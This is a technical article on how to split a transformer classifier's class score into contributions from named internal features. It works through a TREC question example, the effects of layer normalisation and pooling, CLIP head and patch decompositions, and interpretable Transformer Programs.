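# Feature-Level Attribution for Individual Predictions of Transformer Classifiers

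## What a transformer classifier computes and what counts as a feature

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes a piece of text and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The labels might be positive and negative for a film review, topics for a news story, or person, place and organisation for each word of a report. Today's chatbots also use the transformer architecture, but a classifier doesn't generate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents classifiers built on BERT, a transformer from 2018, as a fast alternative to large language models.

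Feature-level attribution explains one such score by splitting it into parts and assigning each part to a feature, meaning a piece of the model's internal state that a person can name. This should identify which features made the score high and where in the text they came from. Judging how far to trust that answer is often harder than producing it. Both tasks require knowing what the network computes between the words and the score.

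### From a sentence to a score

A question classifier sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number (NUM) or a location (LOC). Given the question "How many people live in the world?", the model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word becomes several. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which BERT splits into "scroll" and "ing".

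Each token then becomes a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of that name, uses $d = 768$ for the smaller version. This first vector, called the embedding, is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the sequence. BERT also adds a third vector that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to. At this stage the vector for "world" contains no information about "how many".

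Every layer after the embedding adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This additive structure makes it possible to split a score into parts.

Attention layers are the only layers that move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel. For position $i$, say "world", a head multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is an attention score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one.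 The head then takes a value $x_j W_V$ from each position, adds the values up with those weights, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream with a last matrix, $W_O$. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

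where $d_h$ is the width of the head's queries and keys. Suppose the scores from "world" to "how", "many" and "people" are 2, 1 and 0, and the scores to all other tokens are negligibly low. The weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. What the head adds at "world" is then two thirds a transformed copy of the vector at "how", a quarter of one from "many", and a little from "people".

In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it carries over and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so explaining what a head wrote at "world" doesn't explain why it attended to "how". The attention layer sums the outputs of its heads. In BERT, a head can use information from positions to the left and right, while GPT-2 and other causal models set the attention weights for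 all later positions to zero.

The feed-forward layer, which usually follows attention, processes each position independently. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Each output of $g$ is the activation of one neuron, and the smaller BERT has 3,072 neurons per layer. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the sum of the results to the stream.

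Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This complicates attribution because the standard deviation depends on every entry, so enlarging one part of the vector changes the scale of all the others. The usual remedy, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, is to hold the standard deviation at its value for the given input, which makes normalisation a linear map plus a constant. Modern models normalise the input to each layer. The original transformer, which BERT copies almost unchanged, instead normalises after each addition, which rescales everything already in the stream.

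At the end, a linear classifier turns a final vector $x$ into one number per class:

$$z_c = x\cdot w_c + b_c.$$

This number is the class score, or logit. A softmax over the classes turns the scores into probabilities. A probability is hard to split among features because it depends on the scores of all the classes. The difference between two scores is easier to split. The softmax denominators cancel, so $z_{\text{NUM}} - z_{\text{LOC}}$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference as the output of a two-class model. With more classes, splitting the same difference, called the class contrast, explains only why the model predicted NUM rather than LOC.

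### Three ways to read out a class

The last layer outputs eight vectors for a sentence of eight tokens. Classifiers differ in how they use these vectors, so the meaning of "a token's class score" depends on the classifier's design.

In token labelling, the classifier gives every token its own label. Named entity recognition, which marks names of people, places and organisations, works this way. The class scores at each token are the output, so the highest score at "Paris" decides the label of "Paris". When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word usually takes the label of its first piece, so the scores at the other pieces don't affect the word's label.

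Other classifiers label the whole text and average the final vectors first. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) do this in *Learning Transformer Programs*, where they train small transformers that convert exactly into readable Python code. Since the classifier is linear, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after it:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t\Big)\cdot w_c + b_c \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(x_t\cdot w_c + b_c\big).$$

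The text's score is the average of its tokens' scores, so each token contributes a definite share. A learned weighted average, known as attention pooling, also gives each token a definite share, though the shares are unequal. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over all positions removes this property, because different coordinates then come from different tokens. Any nonlinear step between the average and the final weights also removes it. This matters in practice because the documentation for Hugging Face's *ModernBERT*, an updated BERT, lists a nonlinear activation in the classifier by default.

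The remaining design classifies from the final vector at a single position. BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every text and uses its vector. Causal models have to use the end of the text, since no earlier position has access to all of it. According to Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation, that model and GPT-2 use the last token that is not padding. Anyone can apply the classifier's weights to the vectors at other positions, and some software does so routinely. The default classification head for Llama, Meta's family of causal models, computes scores at every position and then keeps the last, according to Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) in *The Hidden States Cookbook*. But the discarded scores had no part in the prediction, and training did not optimize them to be meaningful.

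The CLS token and its position are the same for every text, so its starting embedding is also the same and cannot help distinguish a question about numbers from one about places. Any information that distinguishes one input from another must reach CLS through attention.

Engineers mostly choose a readout for accuracy, and the evidence on which is more accurate is mixed. Bogachov and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise what users of a chat interface want, with ten random seeds per setting. With the same kind of classifier, averaging scored 2 to 6.5 points of F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) lower than the last token. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found the two within 1.4 points of each other on a three-billion-parameter Llama, with averaging slightly ahead on one dataset and behind on the other. *Pool Me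 Wisely* (2025) reports averaging well ahead of the last token on classification and semantic similarity, and relates the best choice to how much the task depends on the text as a whole. A person explaining a model therefore cannot infer its readout from the task. ModernBERT offers both CLS and averaging as settings of one classifier, and the two require different explanations of the same sentence.

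### Features and contributions

"Feature" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In much of the literature on explaining classifiers, features are the inputs, which for text are the words. In work on the inside of transformers, Ferrando and colleagues use the term for a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. Feature-level attribution requires the second meaning, so a feature here is a named part of a hidden vector.

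The parts of a hidden vector are not labelled, so researchers have to choose what to treat as a feature. The 768 coordinates of BERT's residual stream are not natural candidates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which rules out free rotation and makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful by itself. Friedman and colleagues avoid the problem by building models whose vectors consist of separate variables from the start. For an ordinary trained model, researchers can also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to learn a dictionary of directions.

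Whatever the features are, it matters how they got to the position where the classifier finds them. An embedding feature depends only on the token at that position, or on the position itself. An attention feature is one that an attention head wrote there, so its content comes from one or more source positions (occasionally including the position itself). In a one-layer model with attention and no feed-forward layer, the division is complete. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the final vector of such a model as

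$$x^{(1)} = x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{h} \text{out}_h,$$

with the token and position embeddings first and the heads' outputs after them. Larger models are less tidy. A feed-forward neuron responds to a vector that may already contain both kinds of feature, so it belongs to neither until someone traces its input further back. And from the second layer on, the vector at a source position is itself a mixture of information from several tokens.

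A feature's contribution is the part of a class score, or of a class contrast, that the explanation assigns to it in one prediction. If a feature is a direction $v$ with activation $f$ and feeds the linear classifier directly, its contribution to the score for class $c$ is $f\,(v\cdot w_c)$. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.6, the feature adds 1.2 to the score. A negative contribution lowers the score.

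Friedman and colleagues give an example from TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types. Their averaging classifier labels one question NUM. The question opens with "how many people" and later contains the word "world". The three opening tokens have the highest NUM scores, but most of the other tokens also score high for NUM, including "world". At "world", the embedding features favour LOC, which is reasonable for that word, but the attention features raise the NUM score. One of these attention features comes from a head that mostly copies a word-category variable from the first or fourth position of the question. Here it copied a value shared by "how", "when", "year" and "people".

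### One prediction or the model's rule

The "world" example is a local explanation because it concerns one score on one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across inputs. Friedman and colleagues also give one of these, for a model that labels named entities in Reuters news stories. To see how the model distinguishes locations from organisations, they ranked features by the gap between the classifier's weights for the two labels. Many of the top features were parts of the word embedding. Another came from an attention head that copies a variable from the preceding word. This feature favours the location label when the preceding word belongs to a group including "at" and "In".

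The global ranking shows what effect a feature would have if it were present, but not whether it was present in a given input. For example, the "at" or "In" feature has a large weight but contributes nothing to the label of a word that follows a different word. Features in these models are either on or off, so a single prediction can be explained by finding which features are on and looking up their weights. In an ordinary network, activations vary by degree, and a feature with a modest weight can dominate a particular prediction because its activation is large.

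A heat map, the more familiar kind of local explanation, colours each word according to a single number. This number can be the change in the output when the word is deleted, or the word's embedding multiplied by the gradient of the score, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that embedding. A heat map can show which words matter, but not the path by which they affect the output. It combines the effect of "how" at its own position and the effect of what heads carry from it to "world" into one colour. It would also combine the opposing contributions at "world". If the colours represented the class scores at each position, "world" would be marked as evidence for a number, and a reader might conclude that the model had learned something odd about the word, even though its embedding features favour a location.

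## Splitting one class score into feature contributions

The residual stream is a sum and the classifier at its end is linear, so splitting a class score requires little more than dot products. The procedure takes one forward pass and has five steps.

1. Pick the scored position, the one whose final vector the classifier reads. If the classifier averages over all positions, run the procedure once per token.
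2. Pick a class $c$ to explain, or a pair of classes $c$ and $c'$ to contrast.
3. Write the final vector at that position as a sum of parts, $x=\sum_i f_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its activation.
4. Take each part's dot product with the class weights. Feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(v_i\cdot w_c)$ to the score, or $f_i\,v_i\cdot(w_c-w_{c'})$ to the contrast.
5. Add up the contributions and the bias, and compare the total with the score that the model computed.

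A mismatch in the last step means that a part is missing or the code is wrong. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran this check on language models that label sentences after seeing up to a dozen labelled examples in the prompt. The two classes were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They split the contrast between the two words over every attention head and feed-forward layer, and the total matched the model's own contrast with an average error below 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of these log-ratios: one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

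The check shows only that the parts add up to the total, not that the model works with those parts. Subtracting an arbitrary vector from one part and adding it to another leaves the total unchanged, so other splits would pass too. Gao and Gao call their split an accounting identity and don't count it as a test of faithfulness.

### The "world" example in numbers

The following invented numbers imitate a real case from TREC, the question "How many people live in the world?", where the word "world" scores high for NUM although its embedding favours LOC. Suppose the final vector at "world" consists of two embedding features and two attention features, and the biases are zero.

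| Feature at "world" | NUM | LOC | NUM minus LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding feature A | −0.2 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Embedding feature B | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Attention feature from "how" | +1.4 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Attention feature from "many" | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.2 | +0.9 |

The embedding features contribute −1.5 to the contrast and the attention features contribute +2.4, for a total of +0.9. So the word "world" itself counts as evidence for a location, but the information the attention heads brought in from "how" and "many" outweighs it. If the classifier averages over the question's eight tokens, "world" adds 0.9/8, or about 0.11, to the contrast for the whole question.

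The total would still be +0.9 if the embedding contributed +0.4 and attention +0.5, but the explanation would be completely different. Real models produce such cancellations too. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the contrast between two possible next words in a language model, first by layer and then by feature. In one example, the final layer contributes only +0.7. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contribute +3.5, but features for "assume" and related verbs, along with some others, offset most of it, which the layer total alone doesn't show.

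### Why a contrast is safer than a single score

Adding the same constant to every class score does not change the probabilities. A constant $k$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^k$, which cancels. Scores of 12.1 and 11.2 therefore give the same prediction as 2.1 and 1.2. A feature that adds 10 to every class score would top any ranking of contributions to the NUM score without affecting the prediction.

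A worse problem with single scores is that feature contributions to them can change without affecting any prediction. Adding any vector $u$ to the weights of every class moves all the scores at a position by the same amount, $x\cdot u$, so the predictions stay the same. But each feature's contribution to a single score changes by $f_i\,(v_i\cdot u)$. In the table, embedding feature B contributes +0.1 to NUM. A $u$ that shifts this contribution by −0.3 makes it −0.2, so a feature that seemed to support NUM now seems to oppose it. The contrast stays at −0.4, because $u$ cancels in $w_{\text{NUM}}-w_{\text{LOC}}$. Unlike contributions to a contrast, contributions to a single score therefore depend on whatever shared offset training happened to leave in the class weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the contrast geometrically as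 the projection of the final vector onto the direction given by the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

With more than two classes, the analyst must choose which class to compare against, and the features that separate NUM from LOC may not be the ones that separate NUM from a person's name. Contrasting a class with the average of all classes avoids this choice. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does this for language models by subtracting the average of all the output words' weight vectors before taking dot products. For a classifier, the formula is $f_i\,v_i\cdot(w_c-\bar w)$, where $\bar w$ is the mean of the class weights. The vector $u$ cancels here too. If NUM and LOC were the only two classes, each contribution would be exactly half its value in the last column of the table. With six classes, the average is convenient, but it can obscure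 which features separated the predicted class from a close runner-up.

### What breaks the exact sum

The table assumes that the class weights apply directly to a plain sum. Most trained classifiers transform the sum before applying the class weights, usually with layer normalisation.

With its scale held fixed, the usual repair, each part loses its own mean and is divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the whole vector:

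$$\text{contribution}_i=\frac{(p_i-\bar p_i)\odot\gamma}{\sigma(x)}\cdot(w_c-w_{c'}),\qquad p_i=f_iv_i,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the mean of the part's entries, $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this fixed scale, and so does *Sparse Readout Prism*. For the final normalisation it keeps the sum right. In BERT, the same repair has to follow each part through all the later normalisations as well.

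With the repair, a feature's contribution no longer reliably matches the effect of removing that feature. An invented example shows the two ways they can differ. In it, normalisation ignores the mean and only divides a vector by its length. The final vector is (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 0), so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

The part (0, 4) has a dot product of zero with the class weights, so its contribution is zero. But removing it leaves (3, 0) and raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0, because the vector becomes shorter while its dot product with the class weights stays the same. The part (1.5, 2), which points the same way as the whole vector, contributes 1.5/5 = 0.3, half the score. Removing it leaves (1.5, 2), whose score is still 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

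In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they computed the fixed-scale contribution to the score of the correct next word. They also subtracted the head's output from the final vector, let the normalisation adjust, and recorded how much the score changed. Across 1,000 passages, the two numbers differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the change, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. When they removed layer normalisation from the model by fine-tuning, the gap fell to zero. Removing it made models across the GPT-2 family slightly worse, with a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher on one test set. This doesn't help much with explaining a prediction from a classifier already in use, since the fine-tuned model isn't the one that made the prediction.

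The 49% error is less serious for a contrast than it looks. All classes share the same divisor, so apart from biases it affects the prediction's confidence but not which class scores highest. It can still distort the ranking of features.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that lets the normalisation scale change. Its video classifier is built on a state-space model, not a transformer, and processes its input by updating a running state, but it also has a residual stream with a normalisation before the class weights. The same problem arises as in the (1.5, 2) case, because dot products with the class weights add up exactly to the score but give credit to parts that only stretch the stream. The component of the weights responsible for this made up 32–44% of their length. A gradient would ignore stretching, but it is accurate only for small changes, and the median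 block in this model moved the stream by 24% of its length. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along the straight path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. The resulting contributions also add up exactly to the change in the normalised score. However, each one depends on what was already in the stream when the block wrote, so the method relies on the blocks' natural order, which features written by the same block lack.

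A nonlinear pooling layer causes more trouble. The standard BERT classifier passes the CLS vector through another layer of weights and a tanh function before the class weights apply. One could treat the outputs of the tanh as the features, which makes the split exact again, but these are 768 numbers without names. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, carry the split through the layer instead. They replace the nonlinear function, for this one input, by a straight line through the origin that meets the curve at the actual value:

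$$\theta=\frac{g(a)}{a},\qquad a=\sum_i a_i,\qquad g(a)=\sum_i\theta\,a_i.$$

Every part is multiplied by the same slope $\theta$, so the contributions still add up to the output. For example, suppose that $a=2$ is the sum of two parts, 1.5 and 0.5. Since tanh(2) is about 0.96, the slope is 0.48 and the parts receive 0.72 and 0.24. But because tanh is nearly flat at 2, removing the smaller part would lower the output by only about 0.06, to tanh(1.5). Dividing the output in proportion to the inputs is a reasonable convention, but it is a poor way to predict how the output changes when a part is removed.

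Attribution has to include the classification head, because without the class weights a method cannot distinguish evidence for one label from evidence for another. Modarressi and colleagues compared versions of their method on fine-tuned BERT models by masking the words that each version ranked highest. Dropping the classification head from the analysis damaged the ranking more than dropping the feed-forward layers or the biases did. They also show a sentence pair that the model labels as an entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from the other, where methods that ignore the head highlight the words "or bolted", which matter for the label "contradiction".

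The class bias $b_c$ belongs to no feature, and neither do the biases in the attention layers, feed-forward layers and normalisations. The cleanest treatment is to give biases a separate line in the table. Modarressi and colleagues want everything assigned to words, so they offer two options. The first leaves the biases out, so the parts no longer add up to the class scores. The second divides each bias among the parts according to the size of each part's dot product with it. The choice had only a slight effect in their masking tests. In the example they display, the words keep the same order either way, but sharing out the biases moves the zero point that separates words supporting the label from words opposing it. Readers tend to care a great deal about signs, so an explanation should state which option it used.

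A feature's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from. A dot product measures from an activation of zero, so it compares the feature with its absence. That is natural for features that are either on or off, but less natural for one that is active on nearly every input. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attention feature from "how" contributes +1.7 to the contrast here and +1.5 on the average question. Its contribution is the largest in the table when measured from zero, but only +0.2 when measured from the average, so it explains little about why this question differs from others. Both figures are correct. The zero baseline is suited to explaining the whole score, and the average baseline to explaining what is special about one input.

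### Direct and indirect contributions

The contributions so far count only the direct path from a feature through the residual stream to the class weights. A feature can also influence the score indirectly, when a later layer reads it and writes something else. The later layer's output is part of the sum, so the split includes this influence but assigns it to the last layer that wrote it.

Suppose an early feature at CLS marks a question as asking for a quantity, and its direction is perpendicular to all the class weights. Its direct contribution is then zero. If a neuron in the last layer responds to this feature and writes +2 toward NUM, the split credits the +2 to the neuron, even though removing the early feature would take away most of the evidence. The direct split misses such indirect effects even with a single attention layer, because the embedding at "world" also helps form the query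 that determines where a head attends.

Gao and Gao measured the difference in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. Heads in layers 21 to 29, which they call readers, collect the labels of matching examples from the prompt. The direct split of the average contrast, +0.68, assigns +0.14 to these layers, +0.66 to the attention heads of the last six layers, and −0.11 to the late feed-forward layers, which makes the readers look like a minor part of the model.

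On another set of prompts, they then swapped an example sentence for one of the other class, which lowered the contrast by 1.80 nats. Copying only the outputs of twenty readers from the altered run into the original run lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full effect. When they also held the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, so that the change couldn't affect them, the drop shrank to 0.39. So roughly a third of the readers' effect reached the scores directly, and later heads and feed-forward layers passed on the rest. This proportion doesn't carry over to other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed didn't reduce the readers' effect.

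A small direct contribution is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues address this by passing each component's credit back, layer by layer, to the earlier components that fed it, which adds assumptions at every step.

### CLIP's class score, layer by layer and patch by patch

The best-known use of the additive split on a classifier comes from vision. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The text vectors serve as the class weights. In the relevant version, the image encoder is a transformer that cuts the picture into patches, treats them as tokens, and takes its output from a class token much like BERT's CLS.

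In October 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the image vector as a sum over layers. They then divided each attention layer's output at the class token by head and by patch:

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at patch $i$ before layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch in head $h$, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ maps the result into the space shared with text. The dot product of $c_{i,l,h}$ with a class phrase is the contribution of one patch through one head. Summing these contributions over patches gives a score for the head, and summing them over heads and layers gives a score for the patch. The final normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation from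 the forward pass, and its constant shift is divided equally among the terms.

They tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest of three models, from 75.3% to 74.1% in the middle one and from 78.0% to 76.3% in the largest. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, and nearly all of the direct contribution came from those four.

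Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head's outputs by matching them against a pool of 3,498 short descriptions. Some heads specialised in colours, shapes, counting or places, while others had no clear role. For the middle model, they then projected each late head's output onto its 60 best descriptions and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model.

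The most convincing evidence for these roles comes from an intervention on the Waterbirds dataset, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. The intervention replaced the direct contributions of hand-picked location heads with their averages. In the middle model, accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five attempts with random heads reached 57.7%. The gains in the other two models were smaller, from 45.6% to 57.5% and from 37.2% to 43.3%.

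The patch scores form a heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, the same kind of baseline as the average class above. To contrast two descriptions, they subtracted one map from the other. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, thresholding the class maps correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. This shows that the maps locate the object, but it is weaker evidence that the model relied on those pixels, since a map could trace the dog while the model relied on the leash.

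The 2023 analysis covered only direct contributions. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced each neuron's output through the later attention heads to the class token. Neurons with almost no direct contribution do have an effect along this route, and each one matters for less than 2% of images. When the researchers replaced this effect with its average for all neurons in one layer, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to later layers compensating.

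In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied a version of CLIP built on an older convolutional network. In that network, a nonlinear function follows every addition to the stream, so the output can't be written as a sum over layers. They could split only the last step, in which attention heads pool the final neurons, into a contribution from each neuron-head pair. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about 5%.

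The newest extension, *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of finding out what CLIP detects at a given place in an image. The first scores the final vector at each patch, which the model discards, against the class phrases. The second scores what the class token received from that patch in the last attention layer. Given an object's bounding box, the first method identified the object correctly 11.3% of the time and the second 43.1%. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the correct box in 19.9% of cases with the first method and 65.7% with the second. At least for CLIP, then, the discarded vectors were a poor guide to what the model detected, and the contributions to the class token were more informative. The discarded token scores of a text classifier that reads a single position should be treated with the same caution.

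## Training a classifier whose features can be read

The "world" example works because every part of the final vector has a name, but in an ordinary trained transformer the parts are unnamed. One solution is to restrict the network before training so that its hidden vectors can hold only variables whose values a person can list. Friedman and colleagues call the result a Transformer Program. They started from RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the components of a transformer. The tool Tracr already compiled hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues did the reverse, training the network on data and then converting it into Python. They wanted a model that a program describes completely, whereas milder constraints, such as sparse attention, make some components easier to understand.

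### How the constraints work

The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of variables, each of which takes one of $k$ values and is stored as a one-hot vector of length $k$. One variable is the position in the text. Each word also has several variables whose values are learned in training. The named entity model has four word variables with 32 values each, which allows about a million combinations for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The learned values are just numbers, and a person interprets each one afterwards by listing the words that share it.

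In a standard transformer, layers add their outputs to the same coordinates, so the outputs of different heads overlap. Here each module appends its output to the vector as a new variable in its own slots. Appending is the same as adding to a vector padded with zeros, so the additive split of a class score still applies. Every active slot contains a 1, so an active feature's contribution to a class score is the classifier's weight for its slot.

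An attention head makes three choices: which variable to use as the key, which as the query and which as the value. It also learns a table $T$ of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, which pairs every query value with a single key value. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = v_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \text{the nearest } j \text{ with } T[q_i,k_j]=1,$$

where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the values of the three chosen variables. If no position matches, the head copies from the start of the text. Copying from exactly one position matters because the output is then again a variable with $k$ possible values. An average over several positions would not be.

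The one-to-one table makes it hard to express a rule such as "attend to every smaller number." Friedman and colleagues also tried tables with several matches per row and got similar accuracy, but found the programs harder to understand. Each feed-forward layer is also restricted to taking two variables and producing a new one, so a lookup table with $k^2$ entries describes it in full. For tasks that involve counting, some heads add up matches instead of copying a value.

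Training runs into the problem that gradient descent needs small adjustments, whereas a head either uses a variable or doesn't. The solution is the Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each choice during training with a random blend of the options:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((z_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the learned preference for option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. With preferences of 2 and 1 and no noise, the blend is 0.58 to 0.42 at $\tau=3$, and the weaker option's share is almost zero at $\tau=0.01$.

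After training, the conversion makes the network discrete by taking the most likely option for every choice, then writes each head's table as Python if-statements. The resulting program computes the same function as the discrete network, so an ordinary debugger can step through a prediction.

### Following the "world" score to a list of words

At "world" in the TREC question, the word's own variables favour LOC, and attention features raise the score for NUM. One of these attention features is `attn_1_1_outputs = 7`, the output of a head in the second layer. Its code has three parts. The query is a word variable called `var2`, the key is the position, and the value is another word variable, `var0`. The if-statements cover sixteen values of `var2` and send each one to a fixed position:

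| `var2` at the current word | Position the head copies from |
|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 1 |
| 1, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 2 |

The embedding table then shows which words have the value 7 for `var0`. The most frequent include "how", "when", "year", "people", "time" and "date". The same table gives the `var2` values that determine where the head copies from. For example, the head copies from position 1 at "how", which has the value 5, and from position 4 at "when", which has the value 14.

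The trace ends after one step, even though the head is in the second layer, because all three of its variables come directly from the embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, a second-layer head would take its input from vectors that the first layer had already mixed. A head in a Transformer Program can also use an earlier head's output, which adds a step to the trace, but each copying step still leads back to a single position.

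Every step so far is exact for the discrete model. The weights add up to the class score, the code determines the position, and the table determines the value copied from it. Reading value 7 as "words that suggest a number" is only approximate. That label fits "how" and "date", but the published list of words that training grouped under this value also contains "are", "for" and "there", which have little to do with numbers.

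The code also shows that the head copies from a fixed position near the beginning of the question, where TREC questions usually have an informative word, rather than searching for a number word. A heat map would miss this distinction. Putting "Roughly" in front of "how many" would shift every word by one position, and the head could then copy a different value.

### Why "at" and "In" suggest a location

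In the named entity classifier, the feature that favours a location over an organisation after "at" or "In" can be traced in equally few steps. A first-layer head, `attn_0_3`, uses position as both key and query. Its table maps position 2 to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on, so the head always copies `var3` from the preceding word. When the copied value is V03, the classifier's weights favour the start of a location name over that of an organisation name.

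V03 includes "at", "AT", "In" and "At", but also "Saturday" and "match", so the feature would push a word after "Saturday" toward the location label as strongly as a word after "at". Other values are also mixed. One contains "TORONTO", "BALTIMORE" and "BOSTON" along with the surname "Akram". "Prepositions of place" fairly describes why the V03 rule works on news stories, but the program uses the complete list.

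### Accuracy on real text

On the CoNLL-2003 entity task, whose training set has 14,041 sentences from Reuters stories, the best Transformer Program reached an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label from the training data. Nearly all of the program's advantage came from recall, the share of entities found, which was 71.8% for the program, 62.7% for the standard model and 55.1% for the baseline. Precision was between 80% and 83% for all three.

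The model beat the standard transformer only in a small-scale comparison. Both models had two or three layers and started from GloVe vectors, an older set of pretrained word embeddings, without the large-scale pretraining that modern classifiers build on. Friedman and colleagues also left out longer sentences and replaced rare words with an "unknown" token. BERT scored above 92 on the full dataset in 2018. The result shows that the constraints did no harm at this scale, but it gives little indication of how far the model falls short of a classifier that someone would deploy.

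Friedman and colleagues tested text classification on four datasets: question types (TREC), film reviews (MR), subjective versus objective sentences (Subj) and news topics (AG News). The bag-of-words baseline ignores word order.

| Accuracy, % | Transformer Program | Standard transformer | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 85.6 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| MR | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Subj | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
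| AG News | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |

Only TREC seriously tests the attention features. On film reviews and subjectivity, a bag-of-words model works about as well as either transformer, so a program could score well with hardly any useful information from attention. On TREC, the program beats the bag-of-words model by almost 11 points and trails the standard transformer by 3.

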